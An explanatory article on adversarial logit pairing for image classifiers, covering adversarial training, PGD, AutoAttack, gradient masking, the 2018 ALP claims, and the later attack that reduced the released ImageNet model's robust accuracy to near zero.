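# Adversarial logit pairing and the pairing defences that followed it

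## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and how robustness is measured

Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) trains image classifiers to resist adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the classifier gets them wrong. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed adding to the training loss a penalty on the difference between a network's outputs for a clean image and for its attacked copy. Stronger attacks soon cast doubt on their main result, but later defences still paired the two outputs, most prominently TRADES in 2019. Both the claim and the doubts depend on how one measures robustness, which is much harder than measuring ordinary accuracy.

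### Logits, probabilities and losses

An image classifier computes one raw score for each class. These scores are its logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same number to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities. Multiplying all three by ten raises the first probability to 0.99995 without changing the prediction.

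Training needs a measure of error, and the usual one is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class $y$:

$$\mathrm{CE}(z, y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

In the example the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

KL divergence compares two whole distributions, $p$ and $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

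The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ are equal and positive otherwise. Its value depends on their order. With $p = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $q = (0.5, 0.5)$ it is 0.37, and swapping them gives 0.51. When $p$ puts all its weight on the correct class of a labelled image, the KL divergence equals the cross-entropy.

### What the attacker may do

Any definition of an adversarial example needs a limit on the change, since an attacker who could repaint the whole picture would defeat any classifier. Under the common per-pixel limit, an image $x'$ is adversarial for a clean image $x$ of class $y$ if

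$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \arg\max_k z_k(x') \ne y,$$

with every pixel of $x'$ still in the valid range. The perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ is usually 8/255 (about 0.031 when pixel values run from 0 to 1) on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Tests on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes, have gone up to 16/255. On the handwritten digits of MNIST the customary limit is 76.5/255, or 0.3.

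Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that limits of this kind match real attackers poorly. They defend these limits as precise enough to test, and argue that a model that fails under one will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

The limit is one part of a threat model, which also covers what the attacker knows and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker lacks that knowledge, but definitions differ on what access the attacker still has. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, let the attacker observe the model's outputs, whereas Kannan and colleagues do not allow the attacker even to query the model. Under the stricter definition, the attacker has to build adversarial examples against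 another model and hope that they transfer.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a specific wrong class chosen in advance. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, preferred targeted attacks for ImageNet because an untargeted attack can succeed by causing an unimportant error, such as mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman. Kannan and colleagues followed that advice. However, targeted attacks are harder, so a defence tends to look better against them. Athalye and colleagues note that robustness to untargeted attacks is the more demanding claim for a defender to make.

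### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Most experiments on ALP and its successors use projected gradient descent (PGD) or a variant of it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the following form of the attack standard.

1. Start from a random point within $\varepsilon$ of the clean image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keep only its sign, and move each pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
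3. Project the result back into the permitted region, by clipping any pixel that has moved further than $\varepsilon$ from its clean value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Restart from fresh random points if the budget allows, and count the attack as successful on that image if any run produces an error.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right),$$

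where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\Pi$ for the projection. A targeted attack instead steps downhill on the loss for the target class. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the clean image.

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

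The inner maximisation is a search for the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each training image, which PGD approximates. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the altered images. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at an exact inner maximum is a valid direction for the outer problem. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on adversarial images fall steadily. Every attack step needs its own backward pass through the network, so ten-step training takes very roughly ten times as much computation as normal training.

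One reason to trust PGD to find the worst case is that Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is decent evidence for the networks they examined, which they had trained either normally or against PGD. It does not automatically carry over to a network trained with an extra loss term, whose loss landscape may look quite different.

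### Why a measured accuracy is an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can check every change, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. The attack may miss a change that causes an error, so the measured accuracy is at least as high as the true one, and a weaker attack makes the defence look more robust.

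Mądry and colleagues' results show how much stronger attacks lower measured accuracy, even for a fairly robust model. On MNIST, their adversarially trained network had 93.2% accuracy against PGD with 40 steps and one start. Accuracy fell to 91.8% with 100 steps, and to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of steps from 7 to 20 lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%.

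Those corrections are modest, but a stronger attack can eliminate all of the accuracy reported for other defences. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's "obscurity" to an attack as its true worst-case loss minus the loss the attack causes. One ImageNet defence in the study, a denoiser that cleans up the image before classification, had 75% accuracy under its original evaluation and 0% under the study's, at a limit of only 2/255.

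Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy. Proofs can give a lower bound, but they remain hard to obtain for large networks, so there is usually no useful lower bound. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe one MNIST model with a verified robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Their attacks reduced its measured accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value lies between these two figures.

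### Gradient masking

Large gaps often come from gradient masking, in which a model's gradients give an attacker no useful direction even though adversarial examples still exist nearby. The cause can be deliberate, such as a preprocessing step that adds randomness or has no usable derivative, or it can be an accident of training.

Large logits alone can make a gradient-based attack fail. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is $p_i$ for each wrong class and $p_y - 1$ for the correct one. If the logits are so spread out that $p_y$ is practically 1, all of these terms are practically 0, and in finite-precision arithmetic they can vanish altogether. In a CIFAR-10 example from Croce and Hein, a model with 81.30% clean accuracy kept 79.67% under an attack that maximised cross-entropy, but their full set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing the model's logits by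 a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made ordinary PGD's estimate of its robustness much more accurate.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that should make a reader suspicious:

- one-step attacks do better than iterative ones;
- black-box attacks do better than white-box ones;
- attacks without any limit on the change still fail on some images;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none;
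- raising the perturbation limit does not raise the attack's success rate.

Each describes an attacker who gains nothing from having more freedom or information, which suggests that the stronger attack is malfunctioning. Athalye and colleagues give the example of thermometer encoding, a defence that recodes each pixel value as a string of bits. Combined with adversarial training, it showed 80% accuracy under its inventors' white-box attack, but 67% on examples transferred from another model. When Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the recoding step to compute gradients, accuracy fell to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves by itself.

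The signs do not catch every case, and Carlini and colleagues warn against treating their own, longer checklist as necessary or sufficient. People also still miss the signs. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) points out that the original evaluation of a defence named Sabre reported higher accuracy under 100 steps of PGD than under a single step of FGSM.

### AutoAttack as the common test

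Croce and Hein thought that guidelines alone had not fixed the problem, since even papers that tried to follow them could go wrong. Their answer was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks whose settings stay the same for every model:

- **APGD-CE**, an untargeted version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that adjusts its own step size. It begins with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far.
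- **Targeted APGD-DLR**, the same procedure with a different loss, run against nine target classes.
- **Targeted FAB**, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, also for nine target classes.
- **Square Attack**, a black-box method that uses random search and no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

The loss in the second attack, the difference of logits ratio, answers the scaling problem directly. In its untargeted form it is

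$$\mathrm{DLR}(z,y) = \frac{\max_{j \neq y} z_j \,-\, z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiply every logit by ten and the ratio does not move, so a model cannot hide behind large scores. The targeted form replaces the runner-up with the target class and adjusts the denominator.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the attacks on 49 deterministic models (those without random components) from recent papers and measured lower accuracy than published for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model fell by only 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

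Fixed settings made results comparable across papers and kept researchers from choosing weak attacks to test their own defences. By 2022, the public leaderboard RobustBench was scoring more than 120 defences with AutoAttack, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still calls it a popular benchmark. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, and an attack designed for a particular defence may still do better. Even with a standard test, not all evaluations are careful. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) criticise mismatched models, unverified attack code and uneven computing budgets.

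### Defences in early 2018

Researchers had no such test in early 2018, and published defences had a poor record. Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof, all accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and the team's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

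The two defences that survived both used adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 0.031. At half that limit, it kept over 70%, while the other defence, cascade adversarial training, kept about 15%. Cascade training is relevant here because it already included a term pushing the logits of clean and adversarial images together. Its low accuracy is weak evidence about the effect of that term, however, because the method also relied on fast one-step attacks during its final round of training.

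Early adversarial training on ImageNet gave little robustness to iterative attacks. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had trained a large network on one-step adversarial examples. With perturbations limited to 16/255, it classified 73.9% of images correctly under a one-step attack and 1.5% under an iterative one. A normally trained network classified 0.7% correctly under the iterative attack. They also tried training on iterative examples, saw no benefit, and suggested that much larger models might be necessary. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) likewise described earlier attempts at this scale as unsuccessful, and aimed instead at robustness to black-box attacks.

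Their iterative training had lacked PGD's random start, so there was some reason to think the Mądry method might do better. Nobody had yet shown that it worked on ImageNet, and Athalye and colleagues, who endorsed no other approach, had reservations about how hard it was to scale. Kannan and colleagues investigated whether it would work on ImageNet, and proposed ALP as an improvement on the adversarial training they managed to run.

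## The 2018 defence: what adversarial logit pairing does and what it claimed

Kannan and colleagues, then at Google Brain, ran PGD adversarial training on ImageNet and found that it helped only a little. Adding one term to the loss raised their measured accuracy under attack about sevenfold. The term is simple, but it is harder to judge how much the gain mattered.

### The loss function

Mądry and colleagues had trained on attacked images only. Kannan and colleagues instead filled half of each batch with clean images and half with attacked ones, a variant they named mixed-minibatch PGD (M-PGD). Its objective is the sum of the two losses:

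$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + L(\theta, x, y)\right]$$

They report that training on the mixture worked better than solving the original min-max problem and helped keep clean accuracy high, but they give no figures for training on attacked images alone. M-PGD is the natural baseline for ALP because the two differ only in the pairing term.

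For a batch of $m$ clean images $x^{(i)}$ with attacked copies $\tilde{x}^{(i)}$, ALP minimises

$$J + \lambda \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left\| z(x^{(i)}) - z(\tilde{x}^{(i)}) \right\|_2^2 ,$$

where $J$ is the M-PGD loss on the batch (plus any standard extras such as weight decay), $z(\cdot)$ is the vector of logits, and $\lambda$ is the pairing weight. With $\lambda = 0$ this is plain M-PGD. Kannan and colleagues thought that other distances, such as the sum of absolute differences, might also work, and they preferred the squared distance to a KL-based penalty after trying both on MNIST.

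The effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on how the loss terms are scaled. Kannan and colleagues call their distance an $L^2$ loss but don't specify its normalisation. Averaging over the logits instead of summing divides the penalty by the number of classes, which is 1,000 on ImageNet. Wiyatno and colleagues write the same objective with weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ on the clean and adversarial losses. Setting $\alpha$ to one half weights both losses equally, as in M-PGD, but also halves them relative to the pairing term. Comparing pairing weights across papers or code therefore requires checking both conventions.

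### One training step

A single ALP update runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of labelled clean images.
2. Attack each image with PGD, using the network's current parameters. On ImageNet the attack aims at a chosen wrong class.
3. Run the clean and attacked images through the network and keep both sets of logits.
4. Compute the cross-entropy of each image, clean or attacked, against the true label.
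5. Compute the squared distance between the two logit vectors in each pair, average over the batch, and multiply by $\lambda$.
6. Add the terms, backpropagate, and update the parameters.

The attack in step 2 uses only the classification loss. It searches for a change that causes an error, which may not be the change that moves the logits furthest from their clean values. The pairing term enters only in step 5, after the attack has finished.

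Suppose a three-class network gives a clean image the logits $(5, 2, 1)$ and its attacked copy $(3, 4, 1)$, and the first class is correct. The attack has succeeded, because the second logit is now the largest. The logits differ by $2$, $-2$ and $0$, so the squared distance is $4 + 4 + 0 = 8$. The cross-entropy is 0.066 on the clean image and 1.349 on the attacked one, for a sum of 1.415. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the pairing term adds 4 and brings the total loss to 5.415, so the pairing term is by far the largest part of the loss on this pair.

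The gradient of the pairing term pushes the attacked logits towards the clean ones and, equally hard, the clean logits towards the attacked ones. On its own, it would bring both vectors to the midpoint, $(4, 3, 1)$, where the first class still has the largest logit. With a stronger attack, the midpoint could easily favour the wrong class, and the pairing term would be just as small there because it does not depend on the label. A network that gave every image the same logits would have a pairing term of zero but be useless. The cross-entropy terms are needed to keep the shared prediction correct.

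### Why pair an image with its own original

Adversarial training already penalises a wrong answer on an attacked image. To explain what ALP's second penalty contributes, Kannan and colleagues use the example of a cat photograph that an attacker has altered until the network labels it a dog. Adversarial training supplies the label "cat" for the altered photograph, but it supplies the same label for every other cat in the training set. ALP adds the information that the altered photograph is closer to its own original than to some different cat.

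Suppose the clean logits are still $(5, 2, 1)$, but the attacked logits are $(5, 1, 2)$. Both images get the right label with the same confidence, and both have a cross-entropy of 0.066, so M-PGD does not penalise the difference between them. ALP does, because the attack has swapped the scores of the two wrong classes, which makes the pairing term 2 before weighting. ALP penalises any change in the scores, including changes that don't affect the prediction.

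Kannan and colleagues describe ALP as an additional prior, an assumption built into training. A network trained only on clean images can fit them well but behave arbitrarily on inputs unlike any natural photograph. Adversarial training adds the assumption that a small change to an image should not alter its class. ALP further assumes that a small change should not alter any of the network's scores. In their view, this favours features that are in the picture, such as the position of the cat's ears, over directions that only an attacker would exploit. They also suggest that pairing a network's intermediate features might work.

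Kannan and colleagues also compare ALP with distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the outputs of another. They suggest that ALP distils knowledge from clean images to adversarial ones "and vice versa". In ordinary distillation, the teacher stays fixed and the student learns from the teacher's full set of scores, which carry more information than a label. In ALP, a single network is both teacher and student, and the gradient moves its outputs for the clean and adversarial images towards each other.

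Kannan and colleagues present all of this as a hypothesis. They did not test which features the networks used, so their only evidence for it is the accuracy figures.

### The conditional variance penalty

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) note in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that a penalty of similar mathematical form had appeared in earlier work on a different problem. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, wanted classifiers that keep working when conditions such as lighting, image quality or posture change between training and use. In one of their examples, a network learned to detect eyeglasses from training photographs in which the images of people with glasses were of poorer quality. Its error rate was 2% on similar photographs and 65% when the relation between glasses and quality was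 reversed.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's remedy uses groups of images that share both a class and an identity, such as several photographs of the same person wearing glasses. The training loss penalises variance in the network's predictions within each group. Since the person is the same, differences within the group must come from what they call style features, and the penalty discourages the network from relying on these. Only a small fraction of the training images needs an identity label.

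ALP has the same form if each group consists of a clean image and its attacked copy, and the prediction is the vector of logits. In the example above, the mean of $(5, 2, 1)$ and $(3, 4, 1)$ is $(4, 3, 1)$. Each vector's squared distance from the mean is 2, so the variance is 2, a quarter of the squared distance of 8 between the two vectors. This factor of a quarter is the same for every pair, so $\lambda$ can absorb it.

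Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, however, relied on differences that already occurred among photographs of one object. They proved that, under their causal assumptions, the penalty protects asymptotically against shifts in style. An attacker instead searches for the worst variation available, and does so again after training has finished. Mosbach and colleagues note that the earlier work did not study small worst-case perturbations, so its guarantees do not carry over to ALP.

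### Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing

Kannan and colleagues also wanted to know how much of ALP's effect came from pairing as such, and how much from the choice of what to pair. As a control they tried clean logit pairing (CLP), which needs no attack at all. It splits a batch of clean images into two halves and penalises the distance between the logits of each image in the first half and its counterpart in the second:

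$$J^{\text{clean}} + \lambda \, \frac{2}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m/2} \left\| z(x^{(i)}) - z(x^{(i+m/2)}) \right\|_2^2$$

The pairs are random, so the two images usually belong to different classes. Rewarding similar scores for them seems strange, because a classifier has to give a cat and a truck different scores. Kannan and colleagues were surprised to find that this pairing produced high accuracy under attack on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

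They guessed that the penalty was making the logits smaller and so preventing overconfidence. At least the first part is plausible, because shrinking the logits is an easy way for training to reduce the penalty without causing mistakes. For example, if an image of a cat has logits $(5, 2, 1)$ and an image of a dog has $(1, 6, 2)$, the squared distance between them is 33. Halving every logit reduces it to 8.25 and leaves both predictions unchanged.

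To test the guess, they replaced the pairs with a direct penalty on the size of each image's logits and named it logit squeezing (LSQ). Following the notation of Wiyatno and colleagues, the added term is

$$\lambda \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left\| z(x^{(i)}) \right\|_p ,$$

where $p$ selects the norm. With the ordinary Euclidean norm ($p = 2$), the logits $(5, 2, 1)$ have a size of $\sqrt{30}$, or about 5.5. On MNIST, squeezing gave slightly higher accuracy under attack than CLP did. The best results for both methods required adding random Gaussian noise to the training images.

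Both methods add very little computation because they skip step 2 of the ALP procedure and its extra backward passes. CLP and squeezing reuse logits that the network has already computed, so the added work grows only with the number of classes, regardless of the size of the network or the images. Kannan and colleagues hoped that such methods would lead to defences that are "essentially free", since developers are more likely to adopt a defence that doesn't multiply their computing costs.

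These results complicate the explanation of ALP. CLP pairs random images, which have no common original, so it cannot work by teaching a network that an attacked image resembles its source. ALP may still work that way, but some of its measured benefit could come from whatever makes CLP and squeezing work. The 2018 experiments do not separate these two effects.

### Results on MNIST and SVHN

On MNIST, Kannan and colleagues used the same small network, LeNet, and the same attack as Mądry and colleagues. The attack had a limit of 76.5/255 and took 40 steps of 2.55/255 from one random start. On SVHN, they used RevNet-9, with a limit of 12/255 and ten steps of 3/255. The table gives accuracy under PGD and on clean images.

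| Dataset and training | White-box | Black-box | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, M-PGD | 93.2% | 96.0% | 98.5% |
| MNIST, ALP | 96.4% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 86.4% | 96.8% | 99.0% |
| SVHN, M-PGD | 44.4% | 55.4% | 96.9% |
| SVHN, ALP | 46.9% | 56.2% | 96.2% |
| SVHN, CLP | 39.1% | 55.8% | 95.5% |

(The clean accuracy of M-PGD on MNIST is 98.5% where Kannan and colleagues compare it with ALP and 98.8% where they compare it with squeezing.)

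ALP improved white-box accuracy modestly, by 3.2 points on MNIST and 2.5 on SVHN. Kannan and colleagues do not report how much the results varied over repeated training runs. A stronger version of PGD had lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network by 3.9 points, more than ALP gained.

The exact pairing weight mattered little. On MNIST, weights between about 0.2 and 1 worked, and the final model used 1. On SVHN, most weights from 0.5 to 1 worked, and the final model used 0.5. Above 2, accuracy on SVHN was about the same as with plain adversarial training. Kannan and colleagues write that some pairing "greatly improved accuracies" on SVHN, which is strong wording for a gain of 2.5 points. They don't give a range for ImageNet.

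The methods that need less computation gave more striking results. An MNIST network trained with logit squeezing and no adversarial examples classified 86.4% of attacked images correctly, within seven percentage points of M-PGD. Under black-box attack it was slightly more accurate than M-PGD, as was CLP on SVHN. Adding noise without a logit penalty raised accuracy under PGD on MNIST from nearly zero to about 25%. Kannan and colleagues took this as a hint that other simple changes to training might help. The results could also reflect a weakness in the attack, because a network that resists PGD without being trained on it is a typical case of possible gradient masking. Mosbach and colleagues later found that CLP and squeezing lost almost all their apparent robustness under better-tuned attacks.

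### Training on ImageNet

The main claims concern ImageNet, where the computation needed for the attack steps had been an obstacle. Kannan and colleagues spread the training over 53 machines, each with one Nvidia P100 graphics processor. The system updated the parameters synchronously, combining gradients from 50 machines each time, with the other three as backups for slow or failed ones. Letting each machine update on its own schedule had led to out-of-date gradients and poor convergence. With 32 images per machine, the effective batch was 1,600. Training one model took about six days, or roughly 320 processor-days.

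The network was InceptionV3, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had also used in their earlier attempt, so the results are easier to compare. All adversarial training and testing on ImageNet used targeted attacks.

The tests combined four kinds of attack with two kinds of target. *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, by Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, defines most of these attacks. The simplest takes one step towards the target class. The second makes a small random jump before its single step, to escape the distorted region that one-step adversarial training can create around an image. The other two take many steps, one starting from the clean image and the other, PGD, from a random point. The target was either a random class or the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. The perturbation limit was 16/255, with at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each. Kannan and colleagues report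 the lowest accuracy across all the attacks they tried.

### White-box results and the choice of baseline

The next table gives the ImageNet results. Top-1 accuracy counts an image as correct if the network's first choice is right, and top-5 accuracy if the right class is among its first five choices. A dash means Kannan and colleagues give no figure.

| Training | White-box top-1 | White-box top-5 | Black-box top-1 | Black-box top-5 |
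|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.7% | 4.4% | – | – |
| *Ensemble Adversarial Training* | 1.3% | 6.5% | 47.1% | 74.3% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | 1.5% | 5.5% | – | – |
| M-PGD | 3.9% | 10.3% | 36.5% | 62.3% |
| ALP, InceptionV3 | 27.9% | 55.4% | 46.7% | 74.0% |
| ALP, ResNet-101 | 30.2% | 55.8% | 36.0% | 62.2% |

The paper's abstract reports "an accuracy improvement from 1.5% to 27.9%". Both numbers are in the table, but the first belongs to the older defence of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, who had trained on one-step attacks. Kannan and colleagues' own adversarial training reached 3.9%, so they could credit the pairing term only with the improvement from 3.9% to 27.9%, which is 24 points, or a factor of about seven. Their "20x improvement over the previous state of the art" is roughly correct, but only against the older baseline.

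The abstract's wording led to a misattribution. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) lists 1.5% as the accuracy that Kannan and colleagues claimed for Mądry and colleagues' method. Specialists who were examining the defence closely attached the number to the wrong method, so other readers of the abstract probably did too.

Even with the right baseline, the 24-point gain on ImageNet is much larger than the gains of 3.2 points on MNIST and 2.5 on SVHN. M-PGD had more room for improvement on ImageNet, which may be one reason, but it also had plenty on SVHN, where its accuracy was 44.4%. The results don't clearly explain why pairing should help about ten times as much on ImageNet as on SVHN, so a reader in early 2018 had grounds to ask whether the ImageNet attack was working properly.

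Kannan and colleagues presented the M-PGD result as a conclusive answer to whether multi-step adversarial training scales to ImageNet. They had shown that it converges, but the model got 96 of every 100 attacked images wrong, which is weak evidence of robustness. In a note added in April 2020, *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, which Kurakin and Goodfellow co-wrote, credited a 2019 paper by Xie and colleagues with scaling the method to ImageNet.

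Clean accuracy with ALP was 72%. Kannan and colleagues describe this as a slight dip, comparable to the one Mądry and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10, and consider it worth the gain in accuracy under attack. They do not give the clean accuracy of the normally trained network in the same setup, so the size of the dip is unclear.

They had enough computing power left to train one other network, ResNet-101, with ALP to see whether the architecture made a difference. Its white-box accuracy was slightly higher, at 30.2%. They also used this network to compare ALP with two techniques that need less computation and that earlier researchers had found to improve robustness somewhat.

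Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with a slightly lower one and spreads the remainder evenly over the wrong classes. This discourages extreme probabilities, as logit squeezing does, but the logits can still all be huge as long as the differences between them are moderate. Mixup trains on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion. Under PGD, label smoothing had 1.6% top-1 accuracy and mixup 0.1%, compared with 30.2% for ALP.

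The comparison with label smoothing and mixup is weak evidence about pairing, because ALP also included multi-step adversarial training, while the other two methods use no adversarial examples. A more informative test would have compared ALP with M-PGD on ResNet-101, or added label smoothing to M-PGD, but Kannan and colleagues report neither.

### Black-box results

In the black-box setting, the leading defence was ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples made against other, fixed networks to the training data. A model trained this way had won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences. The method's reported black-box accuracy with InceptionV3 was 66.6%.

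Kannan and colleagues first attacked this rival. They used the multi-step attack with random targets to make adversarial examples against an ALP-trained network, then transferred them to the rival, whose accuracy fell from 66.6% to 47.1%. They argued that adversarial examples transfer better when made against a more thoroughly trained network, and that earlier tests had used networks with only one or two steps of adversarial training. They recommended that future black-box tests use more thoroughly trained networks as the source. This advice does not depend on whether ALP itself is robust, and it may need fewer qualifications than the rest of the ImageNet work.

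ALP's black-box accuracy is given as 46.7% in two tables but 47.1% in the discussion. The second figure may be a slip, since it is also the figure for ensemble adversarial training. The difference is too small to affect the claim that the two methods tie. But ALP matched ensemble adversarial training because the new attack had lowered the latter's accuracy by almost 20 points, and the tie holds only for the attacks that Kannan and colleagues tried. According to the note in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, by April 2020 the best transfer attack had reduced the accuracy of the most robust ImageNet model from that work to 22% at the same limit.

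In the black-box setting, ALP reached 46.7% accuracy, compared with 36.5% for M-PGD. The ResNet-101 version reached only 36.0%, despite its better white-box result. With one network of each kind, it is hard to say whether the architecture, the transfer attack or chance caused the difference.

### How hard the ImageNet attack tried

The 27.9% figure for ImageNet comes from an attack of at most ten steps. Each step can move a pixel by up to 2/255, so ten steps can move it by up to 20/255. That is enough to reach the limit of 16/255 from the clean image, but PGD starts from a random point, and each pixel's permitted range is 32/255 wide. A pixel that starts near one end cannot reach the other in ten steps. On SVHN, ten steps of 3/255 could cover the full range of 24/255. The attack was therefore more restricted on ImageNet, where the claim was largest, and Kannan and colleagues give no results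 showing whether accuracy had stopped falling by the tenth step.

Kannan and colleagues also acknowledged that they had no proof that their models' true robustness was close to the measured value. They wrote that their defences were not yet enough to secure a real system, and that others might develop attacks against them. Engstrom and colleagues did so within about four months, reducing accuracy under attack to 0.6% on an ALP model that Kannan and colleagues had released.

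## The first independent attack on the released ImageNet model

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked a network that Kannan and colleagues had trained and released. The official code was released in July 2018, according to *evaluating logit pairing methods*, the code repository of Mosbach and colleagues, and the attack followed later that month. Engstrom and colleagues used PGD, the attack that Kannan and colleagues had trained and tested against, but ran it for longer.

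### Twenty steps, a hundred steps, a thousand steps

The network was a ResNet-50 that classified ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Engstrom and colleagues used the original claim's threat model, a white-box attacker with a limit of 16/255. The ImageNet tests in the ALP paper had used attacks of at most ten steps, and the released code used 20. Raising the number to 100 lowered the network's accuracy, and the final attack ran for up to 1,000 steps.

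With randomly chosen target classes, this attack left 0.6% of the images correctly classified, compared with the 27.9% that Kannan and colleagues had reported for ALP. The network assigned 98.6% of the images to the class the attacker had picked. An untargeted attack left 0.1% correctly classified, the same as random guessing among a thousand classes.

The attack needed no new loss function and no substitute for a missing gradient, unlike the attack that defeated thermometer encoding. Mosbach and colleagues point out that Engstrom and colleagues also did not search for the best combination of step size and number of steps, which Mosbach and colleagues did in their own tests. A reader of the ALP paper could have found the problem by changing one setting and plotting accuracy against the number of steps.

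### The loss surface around an image

To see why PGD needed so many steps, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss in the neighbourhood of individual test images. An image of this size has 12,288 values (64 × 64 pixels in three colours), so a plot can only show a thin slice of the space around it. They chose two directions:

$$r_1 = \mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y), \qquad r_2 \in \{-1, +1\}^{12288} \text{ at random}$$

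The first direction, $r_1$, is that of an FGSM step, given by the sign of the loss gradient at the clean image. The second, $r_2$, is chosen without any knowledge of the network. The surface's height at $(a, b)$ is the loss on the image $x + a r_1 + b r_2$. No value in the image changes by more than $|a| + |b|$, so every point with $|a| + |b| \le \varepsilon$ is an image the attacker may use, once its pixels are clipped to their valid range.

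The ALP network's loss surfaces were bumpier than those of a normally trained network, and for some images the loss dipped close to the clean input. Bumps matter because PGD uses only the slope at its current point. In a made-up example, the loss along a single line is $L(s) = 0.1s + 0.3 \sin s$, where $s$ is the size of the change in units of 1/255. The loss is 0 at the clean image and about 1.5 at the limit of 16. An attacker who starts at $s = 0$ with steps of 2 finds an upward slope and moves to $s = 2$, where the slope is $-0.025$, slightly downward. Since PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient, it takes a full step back to 0 and then alternates between the two points indefinitely. The attack never gets above a loss of about 0.47, although the loss at the edge of the permitted region is three times as high.

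An attack on a real image can move in thousands of directions. While some pixel values go back and forth, others still have a useful slope, so the attack can usually keep making progress, only more slowly. This fits what Engstrom and colleagues saw when their attack seemed to have failed after 20 steps but had nearly always succeeded by 1,000.

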